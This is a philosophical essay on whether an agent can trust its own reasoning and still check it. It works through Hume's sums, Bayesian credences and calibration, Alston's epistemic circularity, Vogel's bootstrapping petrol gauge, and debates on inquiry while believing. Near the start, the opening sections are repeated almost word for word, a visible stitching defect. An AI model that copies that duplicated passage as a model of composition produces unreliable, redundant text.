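# Can an agent trust its own thinking and still think?

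## What is it to trust one's own thinking, and why might that conflict with thinking?

In epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and belief), self-trust is an agent's trust in its own epistemic process, which is whatever it uses to form and revise its opinions. For a person, that process consists of perception, memory, inference and calculation. Self-trust can seem to conflict with further thinking. For example, a woman has added a column of thirty figures, got 4,182, and wonders whether to add it again. If she trusts the total, a second addition seems a waste of ten minutes, yet doing it anyway seems to show that she didn't trust the total.

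"Thinking" here means changing or testing one's opinions by reasoning, without a new observation. The second addition is thinking in this sense because she has already read every figure and is only working on them further.

The example is an old one. *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of David Hume's eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, notes that merchants seldom take a long sum on trust. They arrange their accounts to give more security than the accountant's skill alone. Hume argues that even adding two numbers is not certain, because a long addition is just a string of such additions. If every one of them were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks it is. The arithmetic supports him. If the column takes 29 small additions, and the woman slips once in every 130 and her slips never cancel out, she will get the whole column right only about 80 percent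 of the time.

### The total, the method and the next answer

"She trusts her adding" could mean at least three different things, and the conflict with checking is different in each.

She might trust a present conclusion, in this case her total of 4,182. The conflict is plainest here, because checking the total reopens a question she had closed. If she is certain of the total, she can learn nothing from checking it, because she would take a different result to mean only that she slipped the second time. If she allows a one-in-five chance that the total is wrong, checking it has a point, but it is less clear that her attitude should be called trust.

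Or she might trust her way of adding, which is a process. This kind of trust gets on much better with checking. A second addition uses the same skill as the first, and she would have no reason to bother with it if she thought the skill worthless. What she can't easily do is test the skill itself by these means. If she habitually reads a badly written 7 as a 1, she can add the column ten times and get the same wrong total every time. A calculator would help, though she would still need her eyes and fingers to use it. (For a reasoner that works only by proof, a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem severely limits how far it can vouch for its own proofs.)

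Finally, she might trust the answer she will have after checking, whatever it turns out to be. This seems compatible with thinking, since it gives her a reason to check, but it makes it awkward to say what she should think in the meantime. If she is ready to let the later answer overrule 4,182, she ranks an opinion she doesn't yet have above the one she is supposed to rely on now. And if she already knows what the later answer will be, she may as well adopt it now and skip the check.

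### Idle thinking and unstable trust

One worry is that the more an agent trusts its conclusions, the less reason it has to re-examine them. Something similar holds between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, anyone who trusts another person accepts some risk of being let down. Monitoring the other person can reduce that risk, but perhaps only up to a point, after which more monitoring means less trust. By analogy, a woman who checks every sum she does has stopped trusting herself to add. I think the analogy is limited, though, because one reason not to monitor other people is respect for them, and she disrespects nobody by checking her own sums.

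## What is it to trust one's own thinking, and why might that conflict with thinking?

In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief, self-trust is an agent's trust in its own epistemic process, meaning whatever it uses to form and revise its opinions. For a person, this is perception, memory, inference and calculation. Self-trust is puzzling. Suppose a woman has added a column of thirty figures, got 4,182, and wonders whether to add it again. If she trusts the total, a second addition seems like a waste of ten minutes, but if she does it anyway, she seems not to have trusted the total.

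"Thinking" here means changing or testing one's opinions by reasoning, without a new observation. The second addition is thinking in this sense because she has already read every figure and is only reasoning further about them.

The example is old. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume noted that merchants seldom take a long sum on trust. They arrange their accounts so that the books give more security than the accountant's skill alone. Hume argued that even short additions are not certain. A long addition is just a string of additions of two numbers, so if every one of those were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks it is. The arithmetic supports him. If the column takes 29 small additions, the woman slips once in every 130 of them, and her slips never cancel out, she will get the whole column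 right only about 80 percent of the time.

### The total, the method and the next answer

"She trusts her adding" could mean at least three different things, and the conflict with checking is different in each.

She might trust a present conclusion, such as this total, 4,182. The conflict is plainest here, because checking the total reopens a question she had closed. If she is certain of 4,182, the check cannot teach her anything, because a different total would only persuade her that she made a mistake the second time. If she allows a one-in-five chance of error, the check clearly has a purpose, but it is less clear that her attitude counts as trust.

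Or she might trust her way of adding, which is a process. This kind of trust gets on much better with checking. A second addition uses the same skill as the first, and she would have no reason to bother with it if she thought the skill worthless. What she can't easily do is test the skill itself by these means. If she habitually reads a badly written 7 as a 1, she can add the column ten times and get the same wrong total every time. A calculator would help, though she would still need her eyes and fingers to use it. (For a reasoner that works only by proof, a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem severely limits how far it can vouch for its own proofs.)

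Finally, she might trust whatever answer she will have after checking. This gives her a reason to check, so it seems compatible with thinking, but it leaves a problem about what she should think in the meantime. If she is ready to let the later answer overrule 4,182, she ranks an opinion she doesn't yet have above the one she is supposed to rely on now. And if she already knows what the later answer will be, she may as well adopt it and skip the check.

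### Idle thinking and unstable trust

One reason trust might conflict with thinking is that the more an agent trusts its conclusions, the less reason it has to go over them. Trust between people is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, anyone who trusts another person accepts some risk that the other will fail them. Monitoring that person can reduce the risk, but perhaps only up to a point, after which more monitoring means less trust. By analogy, a woman who checks every sum she does has stopped trusting herself to add. The analogy is limited, though, because one reason not to monitor other people is respect for them, and that reason doesn't apply when she checks her own work.

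The other worry is that thinking makes trust unstable. Hume described how checking one's work can raise confidence, while checking one's own reliability can lower it. A mathematician grows more confident of a proof each time he runs over it, and more confident still when friends approve. But he may then ask how reliable his own judgement is, and how reliable his estimate of that reliability is. Hume argued that each further step reduces the original confidence, until none remains. He did not believe that anyone actually ends up with no opinions this way, because he thought nature makes people judge as it makes them breathe. That describes what people do, but leaves open whether a person who has begun to doubt has any reason to stop.

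### Relying on a faculty and trusting it

So far "trust" has covered both reliance and trust proper, which philosophers usually separate. *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* (Dormandy 2020) describes relying on someone as, roughly, planning on the supposition that they will do a certain thing. The stock example is Immanuel Kant, who supposedly left his house so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. They relied on him but didn't trust him to be on time, and they would have had no cause to feel betrayed if he had overslept. Most accounts treat trust as reliance plus something else. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, but many look for whatever makes it fitting to feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, when the trusted person fails.

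This makes self-trust look odd, because a memory has no obligations to its owner and so seems unable to betray them. Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, accepts this point about faculties. She argues that people depend on memory or arithmetic much as they depend on a telescope, and that if it fails them they can regret having relied on it but can't sensibly resent it. But she thinks self-trust also includes confidence in one's own willpower and feelings of certainty, which go beyond reliance. To illustrate the role of these feelings, she describes a traveller who keeps checking that her passport is in her bag, although she distinctly remembers seeing it there and believes that her memory is reliable. Even if she forced herself to stop checking, and so relied on her memory, she would not fully trust herself as long as the anxiety lasted.

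According to Tanesini, the traveller would agree, if asked, that her memory is good enough evidence, but she finds it hard to treat the question as settled. This is Tanesini's reply to the objection that the traveller simply has inconsistent beliefs, and that half of her thinks the passport is missing. The traveller also could not always settle the question by reasoning more. To decide whether she has enough evidence to stop, she would have to weigh the evidence about her evidence, and then decide whether she had weighed *that* enough. Tanesini concludes that something other than deliberation must sometimes end an inquiry, and she thinks feelings do this.

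In *The politics of intellectual self-trust*, Jones (2012) describes self-trust as a stance towards one's own methods that is partly a matter of feeling. She denies that it consists in a readiness to rely on those methods or in beliefs about which ones are reliable. In *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust* (2021), she puts less weight on feeling and more on what a person counts as a reason to revisit a judgement. People who trust themselves too much seldom see such reasons, while people in a crisis of self-trust see them everywhere.

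The distinction between trust and reliance matters here because a person can easily rely on something and still check it. A climber relies on a rope that she inspects every morning. The woman can enter 4,182 in the ledger, use that figure to pay a bill, and add the column again after lunch. If trusting one's own thinking does conflict with thinking, the conflict probably comes from whatever trust adds to reliance. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, the two conflict almost by definition. On Jones's view, the conflict is a matter of degree, since a person can trust herself a good deal and still recognise a good reason to look again.

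### Credence, calibration and accuracy

Much of the debate about self-trust uses numbers called credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, for example, someone who is 80 percent confident of a claim has credence 0.8 in it. Suppose the woman has credence 0.8 that the column adds up to 4,182. She gives 0.15 to 4,192, since she may have dropped a carry, and 0.05 to 4,082. Her credences sum to 1, as the rules of probability require when exactly one of the possibilities must be true. Credences that obey these rules are called coherent.

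Now a bank statement arrives. She is sure that it gives the right total, but coffee has blotted out everything except the last two digits, 82. The standard rule for updating on evidence, called conditionalization, has her do two things:

- drop to 0 every possibility that the evidence excludes, here 4,192;
- multiply the credences that are left by a common factor, so that they sum to 1 again.

The remaining probabilities, 0.8 and 0.05, add up to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 gives about 0.94 for 4,182 and 0.06 for 4,082. She is still 16 times as confident of 4,182 as of 4,082, because the digits favoured neither. The statement is a new observation, so she changed her mind without thinking in the sense used here.

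Where might a number like 0.8 come from? Hume suggested that a reasoner should keep a kind of history of the occasions when her understanding deceived her, and compare them with the occasions when it did not. An agent whose credences match such a record is calibrated: among all the claims to which it gives credence 0.8, 80 percent are true. (Jones also writes of "well-calibrated" self-trust, but she means trust that roughly tracks a person's competence, which needn't involve numbers at all.)

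Accuracy, by contrast, is how close credences are to the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The usual measure is the Brier score, which squares the distance between the credence and that value. If the total really is 4,182, the woman's credence of 0.8 in it gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If the total is something else, the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64. Lower scores are better. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts a minus sign in front, so higher scores are better, but the ranking is the same.) The score for several credences together is the sum of their penalties. If 4,182 is right, her three credences score 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.065 before the bank statement and about 0.007 after it.

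Under the Brier score, a coherent agent expects her own credence to score better than any other. Suppose her credence in 4,182 is 0.8. She gives a chance of 0.8 to a penalty of 0.04 and a chance of 0.2 to a penalty of 0.64, so she expects a penalty of 0.16. For a credence of 0.7 or 0.9 she would expect 0.17, and every other number also does worse than 0.8. A measure by which every coherent agent expects her own credence to score best is called a proper scoring rule. So a coherent agent that cares about accuracy, and measures it by such a rule, will never want to swap its credence for some other particular number, which is a modest sort of trust in its present conclusion.

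The agent can still gain by thinking, and calibration helps to show why. Suppose the woman adds 100 columns, gives each total credence 0.8, and gets 80 of them right. Her calibration is perfect, and her average penalty is 0.16. She then checks all 100 without error and moves to credence 1 in the 80 correct totals and credence 0 in the rest. She is still perfectly calibrated, but her penalty is now zero. She had trusted her adding to the right degree the first time, but she didn't know which 20 totals were wrong.

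### The agent that never needs to add

Given the figures in the column, a total of 4,192 is a contradiction, just as 2 + 2 = 5 is. Coherence requires credence 0 in every contradiction and credence 1 in every logical truth, however long they take to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related rule, No Drop: if one claim entails another, one's credence in the first should not exceed one's credence in the second. The woman can see the figures, so she is practically certain what they are. On the usual treatment of arithmetic, the figures entail the total, so by No Drop she should be practically certain of the correct total before she has added anything.

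The general form of this idealisation is logical omniscience, in which the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes and so never needs to think. It can still learn from a bank statement, because an observation can rule out something that could have been true. Reasoning rules out only what could not have been true, and the agent gave that credence 0 from the start, so conditionalizing on the result of reasoning would leave its credences unchanged. The agent could trust its conclusions completely without giving up any useful check, so the worries about idle thinking and unstable trust would not apply to it.

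As Hájek and Lin (2017) point out, Bayesian epistemology (the study of rational credences) takes an ideally rational agent as its model, while traditional epistemology is typically about what human beings know and believe. For many questions about evidence, it does little harm to assume that logical reasoning takes no effort. But that assumption leaves nothing to study when the question is how agents check their own reasoning. The woman is all but certain of the figures but only 80 percent confident that they add up to 4,182. Strictly applied, No Drop makes her doubt a mistake, although any sensible accountant would share it.

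## Must a thinker trust its faculties before it can think?

The woman who adds her column a second time checks her arithmetic with more arithmetic, and even if she used a calculator, she would rely on her eyes to read it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it useless to show by reasoning that reason is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared it to asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar will both say yes. But people have to use their faculties to think about anything, including whether those faculties work, so thinking seems to require trusting them.

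### Looking to see whether one can see

Alston's (1986) main case in *Epistemic Circularity* is sense perception. Suppose a guest believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and her host wonders whether she is right. He can go and look, but then he relies on his own eyes. He can set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston even imagines a science of ecology so advanced that the host could infer that the bird was there, much as astronomers inferred that Neptune existed before anyone had seen it. But people would have built that science on observations, and the host would need more observations to apply it to his garden.

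Indirect arguments have the same problem. People who rely on their senses make successful predictions, control much of what happens around them, and mostly agree about what they see, which looks like good evidence that the senses work. But they look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to find out whether other people agree.

Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

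The simplest argument for the reliability of perception appeals to its track record. Someone checks a large sample of her perceptual beliefs, finds that 97 percent were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But she can consider herself entitled to the premises only if she takes perception to be reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. He adds that she assumes perception is reliable in practice, by believing what she sees, even if she has never had the thought "perception is reliable".

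Alston thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing there is a tree in front of her as long as it looks that way to her and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. Then she can form justified beliefs about one tree after another without first being justified in any view about perception, and enough of these beliefs can support the general claim that perception is reliable. Someone might object that she also needs a justified belief that such appearances are reliable. Alston replies that one could then demand a further justified belief, that appearances *plus* this belief are reliable, and so on forever. Something has to be enough by itself, and he sees no reason why the appearance can't be.

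Alston acknowledges limits to the argument. It can't persuade anyone who really doubts their senses, because they would doubt its premises too. It can reassure someone who relies on their senses in practice but can't see a good reason to. And nobody can finish showing that their beliefs are justified. If the woman insists on defending every premise she uses, within a few steps she will need the reliability of perception as a premise, and that *is* a logical circle. Alston compares this to tying things down with rope. She can tie down any belief as firmly as she likes, but she can't also tie down every rope she uses.

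### Confidence without a guarantee

Even if Alston is right that circular arguments can justify, a person may want some reason to use her faculties at all. According to Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, Richard Foley answers that a rational belief is one that would survive the believer's own criticism on reflection, given that she wants accurate and comprehensive beliefs. She examines her methods from the inside and corrects what she finds wrong. If the resulting picture of the world is coherent and implies that her ways of forming beliefs are reliable, she has done the best that anyone can. A brain in a vat, fed with illusions, could do all of this and still be wrong about nearly everything. Foley accepts this, but thinks the believer's confidence is rational even without a guarantee that she is right.

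This reflection has to start somewhere, and Fricker finds Foley's account of the starting point thin. She adds the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can form beliefs without using their faculties, so it can't be true that people ought not to use them, and therefore they may. She points out that this permission is weak, because it gives no positive ground for using them. She also thinks Foley worries too little that reflection might go badly. He discusses experiments in which people fall for certain fallacies, and concludes that they can and must learn to reason better. But reflection might leave people with more doubts about their methods than they began with.

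Keith Lehrer argues for self-trust more directly in his book *Self-Trust* (1997). He accepts that he is trustworthy in what he accepts when he is trying to get at the truth. If he is, then he is reasonable to accept the things he accepts, including that he is trustworthy. Lehrer knows that this is a loop, and compares his trustworthiness to the keystone of an arch, which supports the other stones and is held up by them. The weakness is that a crystal gazer who considers himself trustworthy could argue in the same way. His argument would fail if he were not trustworthy, but he couldn't discover that from the argument.

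Linda Zagzebski (2013) argues in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* that people naturally desire truth and naturally believe that they can get it. She says that they must trust this desire in order to lead a normal life, and that trusting it requires basic trust in their faculties. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such trust consists of believing that one's faculties will lead to the truth, feeling trust that they will, and treating them as if they will.

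Learning about epistemic circularity disturbs this trust, because the person wanted a proof that her faculties work and finds that she can't have one. Zagzebski's reply depends on her view that being rational is doing what we naturally do, only better. People naturally try to resolve conflicts among their attitudes. If a person does this conscientiously, using her faculties as well as she can to get the truth, and ends up trusting them, Zagzebski counts her trust as rational.

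Fricker (2015), in *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally*, objects that getting rid of inner conflict is different from being epistemically rational, and sometimes conflicts with it. Suppose a man reads in a leaflet that his new medicine may be distorting his judgement. He could end the conflict by choosing not to think about the warning, which would make him calmer but less rational. Zagzebski can answer that a conscientious man wouldn't do that, but then conscientiousness explains most of his rationality and harmony adds little. Pritchard (2014), in *Zagzebski on Rationality*, argues that her account is particularly vulnerable to radical scepticism. He may be right, since a person could also restore harmony by giving up the belief that her faculties lead her to the truth.

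### Trust that nobody has to earn

Crispin Wright and Annalisa Coliva both start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein compared some propositions to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. People can question and doubt things only because they leave other things undoubted, such as that the earth has existed for a long time.

Wright agrees with the sceptic that before what a person sees can justify her beliefs, she must already have some right to assume that her senses are reliable. This right can't come from evidence, so he concludes that it is unearned and calls it an entitlement. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that someone who refused to take anything for granted would achieve not more rigour but "merely cognitive paralysis". The encyclopedia objects that this makes it practically sensible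 to assume that the senses are reliable, but gives no reason to think that they are. A sceptic could agree that people should keep relying on their senses and still doubt that their senses are reliable.

Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, thinks that trust needs no such entitlement. She describes trust as a stance of openness and unquestioning reliance that people take towards their own senses and memory, other people, objects and textbooks. They have it before they can form beliefs for reasons. A child acquires a language and ways of finding things out by trusting what adults tell him, and he needs these before he can ask whether adults are reliable. Coliva says that if people had waited for enough evidence before trusting one another, the species would have died out first.

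She doesn't think this trust has to stay blind. If a woman's memory repeatedly fails in normal conditions, it becomes rational for her to distrust it, but failures while she is recovering from concussion are no reason to distrust it in general.

Wright holds that trusting is risky and that the entitlement makes it rational to take the risk. Coliva disagrees, saying that trust towards hinges involves no risk, only dependence. This is hard to reconcile with her remark elsewhere in the paper that trust opens people up to being let down. Perhaps she means that a person with no alternative isn't gambling.

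But having no alternative may not amount to trust. Coliva herself distinguishes trusting a car to start from taking a car you know is faulty because there is no other. In the second case, she says, the driver uses the car without trusting it or relying on it. A sceptic could claim to use his eyes the same way. Coliva's best answer is probably that nobody could use *all* their faculties that way. She quotes Wittgenstein's remark that when he calculates, he trusts his memory throughout and has no doubt that the figures on the paper aren't changing by themselves. The woman can suspect her total, but to find the mistake she has to remember which figures she has already added.

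### The gauge that was right 100 times out of 100

Jonathan Vogel (2000) raises a problem for any account that lets people use a faculty before they have checked it. In his example, Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. The gauge is very reliable, but she doesn't know that. One day she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then infers that the gauge was right, because it read "full" and the tank is full. She does this 100 times, records 100 successes, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

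Each step looks permissible. Roxanne can read a dial, she forms her belief about the tank reliably, and a long run of successes is normally good evidence. But she would have written down the same 100 successes if the needle had been stuck on "full" throughout. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* contrasts this with an independent check, such as comparing the gauge with a dipstick, which could have shown that the gauge was wrong. Vogel called Roxanne's procedure bootstrapping.

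Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the gauge is a good one, right 99 percent of the time, or a bad one, right half the time. She then checks it against an accurate dipstick, and the two agree ten times in a row. The chance of that is about 0.90 with a good gauge and 0.001 with a bad one, so her credence that the gauge is good should rise from 0.5 to about 0.999. But if she instead checks the gauge against a figure for the tank's contents that she read off the gauge itself, the two are certain to agree whether the gauge is good or bad, so her credence should stay at 0.5 however often she repeats the check.

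On any one occasion, her credence that the gauge is right should be 0.745, halfway between 0.99 for a good gauge and 0.5 for a bad one. That may be enough for her to believe it. But if the gauge's errors are independent of each other, her credence that it was right all 100 times should be only about 0.18, because a good gauge would have a 37 percent chance of such a run, a bad one would have practically none, and she doesn't know which she has. She ignores her doubt each time she records a success as a fact, and so ends up believing something that is probably false given her own credences.

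Vogel's target was reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Every process Roxanne uses is reliable, so a reliabilist seems forced to say that she comes to know that the gauge is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Stewart Cohen (2002) showed that the same problem affects every theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that it is reliable. Alston's defence of track records depends on a very similar idea. He could reply that a petrol gauge is not a basic source, since nobody just sees how full a tank is. But *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* sets out Cohen's version with coloured cards, in which a person reasons that card 1 looks red, so it is red, so it is the way it looks. After enough cards, she concludes that her colour vision is reliable, and Alston's principle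 allows every step of her reasoning.

In a later book, which the encyclopedia also quotes, Alston admitted that track-record arguments do not separate trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. If crystal gazing is reliable, a crystal gazer can use its track record to show that it is.

If a person had to know that a source was reliable before she could learn anything from it, Roxanne couldn't use her gauge readings to show that the gauge is reliable, but nobody else could learn anything either. To know that one source is reliable, a person would need another that she already knew to be reliable, and she would soon run out. Wright's entitlements are meant to avoid this. On this view, Roxanne still can't establish by her 100 readings that the gauge is reliable, because she needed a right to assume it before she could use them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this blocks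 the track-record argument for perception. If a person is already entitled to trust her senses, it is unclear what stops her from also gaining ordinary evidence that they are reliable, since an entitlement is a different kind of thing from evidence. The same doubt seems to apply to the coloured cards.

Coliva can dismiss the cards more easily. She holds that evidence can't support a hinge that it presupposes. If the reliability of the senses is a hinge, no number of cards could support it, and it never needed their support. She can treat the gauge as an ordinary object that Roxanne trusted first and could now test with a dipstick.

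Foley can also reject the record, because Roxanne's confidence wouldn't survive her own criticism once she noticed that she would have got 100 successes whether or not the gauge was reliable. Zagzebski can say that a conscientious driver would want a better test, but she can't appeal to harmony, since a perfect record would have settled Roxanne's mind. Lehrer can't reject the record with his argument alone. It implies that if Roxanne is trustworthy in what she accepts, she is reasonable to accept that the gauge is reliable, unless a trustworthy person wouldn't accept things on such grounds.

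Foley's self-examination differs from reading the gauge against itself because it can come out badly. People have found fallacies in their own reasoning by reasoning, and have discovered visual illusions by looking again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's related point that if someone's vision went wrong at random, it would give her many inconsistent beliefs, and she would notice. A systematic fault is harder to catch, as with the woman who always reads a badly written 7 as a 1. So a faculty can test itself to some extent, and the value of the test depends on how likely it is to expose a fault.

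### How much trust does thinking need?

Every check uses some faculty that the thinker isn't checking at that moment, but that doesn't mean there is some faculty she can never check. Similarly, a ship needs somebody awake on every watch, but no one person has to stay awake for all of them. Alston makes a similar point about assumptions: people could perhaps argue successfully for any one of them, but they can't do it for all of them at once.

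A thinker therefore has to trust her epistemic process as a whole, but only far enough to expect that one part of it can correct another. She can do that while believing that it often goes wrong. The woman who gets 80 columns in 100 right has good reason to keep using her arithmetic, even though, on that record, the total she has just written down has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

Some of Coliva's hinges are particular claims and may look like exceptions, but she allows that people can give up many of these. When Wittgenstein wrote, for example, it was a hinge that nobody had ever been on the moon. The hinges she thinks every inquiry presupposes, such as that there are physical objects, are not conclusions that anyone reached by thinking. If the woman crossed out a conclusion she did reach by thinking, such as the total 4,182, she would still have everything she needs to add the column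 again.

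## Can one trust a conclusion and still inquire into it?

The woman can add the column of figures again without crossing out her first total, 4,182. But some philosophers think it would be a mistake for her to keep believing that total while she checks it, or at least that she couldn't really be trusting it.

### The rope nobody thinks about

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that consists in not asking whether a thing will do its job. His main example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, and her life already depends on this one, but she can't stop worrying about it. She relies on the rope without trusting it. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope, so she can think about the climb. Beginners can get to that point by climbing a little above their last anchor and jumping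 off, over and over, until falling bores them. They had good evidence from the start that the rope would hold, and the practice mostly gets them to stop questioning whether it will.

Nguyen trusts the calendar on his phone in the same way. When an alert comes, he goes to the appointment, and when none comes, he assumes he has nowhere to be.

On his account, to trust something is to be disposed both to accept immediately that it will do its job and to deflect questions about whether to accept this. He borrows the structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which someone who resolves to give up smoking also intends not to reconsider. Someone who trusts can still reconsider, as a climber should on seeing that the rope is frayed. But reopening the question takes a stronger reason than would count against the rope if the question were already open.

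People need this attitude, he argues, because they cannot hold every step of a long argument in mind at once. They have to accept their earlier conclusions from memory, without the reasons for them. When the woman reaches the twentieth figure in a column, she adds it to a running total and no longer has in mind the nineteen figures that produced it. If she stopped to question each running total, she would never reach the bottom. So much of thinking depends on not questioning earlier conclusions, even though they may be wrong. If she slipped at the twelfth figure, trusting the running total carries the mistake into the answer.

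Nguyen can use the same account to answer Tanesini, who thinks that people can regret relying on a faculty but can't sensibly resent the faculty itself. Nguyen thinks it is reasonable to feel betrayed by a failing memory, because it was a working part of the person and has stopped functioning as one.

While the woman is asking whether the column really comes to 4,182, she isn't showing the unquestioning attitude. But trust in this sense is a disposition, and a disposition can survive an exception, as an even-tempered man can lose his temper once and still be even-tempered. So she can trust her total and still check it once for a particular reason, but she doesn't trust it if she is ready to reopen it at any moment.

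It is harder to say whether she still trusts her adding. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how often memory fails and admits that her own is no exception. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question particular memories, such as what she had for breakfast or when she is seeing the doctor. By this standard, the woman could keep statistics on her own slips and still trust her adding, but she would no longer trust it if she routinely checked her totals. This seems backwards, since trust in a method had seemed to be the kind of trust that is compatible with checking. But she can choose which method to trust. If her rule is to add every column twice and enter the figure when the two totals agree, she can follow it without questioning the result. Hume's merchants did something similar with their accounts.

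### What Inspector Morse can't wonder about

An actor preparing for a role could follow a detective who is investigating a bank robbery, knocking on the same doors and reading the same papers all day. The actor still wouldn't be inquiring into who robbed the bank, as the detective is, because he has no interest in the answer. Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, uses this case to show that inquiry is more than a series of actions. An inquirer also needs a questioning attitude, such as curiosity or wondering.

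Friedman uses three versions of the fictional detective Inspector Morse to test whether someone can have such an attitude towards a question while believing an answer to it. In each, Morse is investigating the murder of an Oxford doctor. In the ordinary version, he doesn't know who killed her, and he wonders. In the second, he shot her himself. He still visits the scene and interviews witnesses to avoid suspicion, but he isn't wondering who killed her. In the third, an old enemy killed her and planted false memories that convince Morse he did it. This Morse also only pretends to investigate, and he isn't wondering either. He doesn't know who the killer is, so his belief, rather than knowledge, must be keeping him from wondering.

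Friedman concludes that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. A detective who believes only that the killer was one of the doctor's colleagues has a partial answer and can keep inquiring. She doesn't say it is impossible to inquire while believing a complete answer. A man who has momentarily forgotten that he knows where his keys are may well wonder where they are. But she thinks it is a fault, like believing both a claim and its negation, which people also do only when they don't notice the conflict. This would explain why it sounds odd to say "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor."

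The rule is less strict than it sounds. It lets believers take in new evidence, and even look for evidence to convince a stubborn friend. They can also double-check a belief if they first suspend judgement about it. A woman who believed a column of figures added up to 4,182 would have to suspend judgement about the total, add the column again, and then return to her belief.

Friedman thinks the rule also explains why people seem to know less when more is at stake. If a surgeon ought to check which arm to amputate, and nobody ought to check something while already believing an answer, then the surgeon ought not yet to have a belief about which arm it is. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* makes a similar argument about a restaurant bill. Andrea has worked out that the bill comes to $45, and then gets evidence that she may have made a mistake. She ought to double-check, and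 this duty conflicts with keeping her belief.

Both arguments assume that the person ought to check, and it matters what kind of "ought" this is. According to *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, epistemic norms never require anyone to inquire or do anything else. If that is right, the surgeon's duty to look at the chart comes from what she owes her patient, and it is much less clear why that duty should make it wrong for her to believe what her evidence already supports.

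The conflict Friedman describes also depends on outright belief. She argues that degrees of confidence don't settle questions the way beliefs do. If the woman is 80 percent confident that the total is 4,182 but doesn't believe it outright, she can still be curious about the total. The conflict arises only when she takes 4,182 as the answer.

### The student who finishes early

Riley is taking an algebra exam, solves an equation, and gets x = 15. Riley is good at algebra and so knows that x is 15. With time left at the end, Riley puts 15 back into the equation to see whether it works. Woodard (2022) holds in *Why Double-Check?* that Riley does nothing wrong by checking and knows the answer the whole time.

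On Friedman's view, Riley should give up the belief before checking it, and would then lose the knowledge too, since knowledge requires belief. Woodard thinks this view is wrong about careful people. Suppose two students, Alysha and Brad, both know the answers to many of the questions. Alysha prepared well and has time to check her work, while Brad studied less and has no time left. On Friedman's view, Alysha would know less than Brad while she checked her answers, just because she finished early.

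Woodard gives several reasons for checking what one already knows:

- Deming knows she locked her front door, but goes back and tries it to be certain, and perhaps also to know that she knows.
- Sam has credence 0.9 that he packed a bottle of hot sauce. He looks now because the memory is fading, and looking will make his confidence harder to shake.
- Carla's team knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain dense bodies. They look again with an electron microscope, because it works on different physical principles and so is open to different errors.

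All of these people may know that their conclusions are true, unless knowledge requires so much that hardly anybody has any. Riley's check is the only one that uses only reasoning. Putting 15 into the equation is also a better check than solving it again, because it takes different steps, so a slip made in solving for x is unlikely to recur.

Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* proposes a condition that such cases can meet. One may inquire into a question only if it isn't rational to be sure that inquiring will bring no epistemic improvement. At credence 0.8, the woman can't be sure that inquiring will bring no improvement, whether or not she also believes her total.

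This rule suggests another reading of the Morse stories. When Morse is the murderer, he doesn't wonder who killed the doctor, but he is also certain that he did it and expects to learn nothing from investigating. Riley believes that x is 15 and still has something to gain. So Morse may not wonder because he has no doubt, while most believers have some. Friedman says that belief is compatible with doubt. To tell whether belief or certainty keeps Morse from wondering, she would need a Morse who believes that he did it but isn't sure, and it seems quite natural for that Morse to wonder.

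Woodard rejects Friedman's assumption that inquirers must suspend judgement. She thinks they need only be open to finding out that they were wrong, or to improving on their belief. Someone might object that Riley is asking only whether Riley *knows* that x is 15, not whether it is. Woodard replies that this confuses the reason for a check with its subject. Deming may try the door to know that she knows it's locked, but she is finding out whether it's locked.

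We can also say that a checker keeps her belief but doesn't use it as a premise while she checks. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, holds that whatever a person knows is available as a starting point for inquiry, but that she may have good reason to set some of it aside. Double-checking then makes sense, though it would seem pointless if she simply started from the answer. The second addition requires setting the total aside. If the woman used 4,182 as a premise, she would confirm it however badly she had added, like Roxanne testing her petrol gauge against its own readings. So she covers the total with her hand and adds from the bottom. She can still use the same total to pay a bill.

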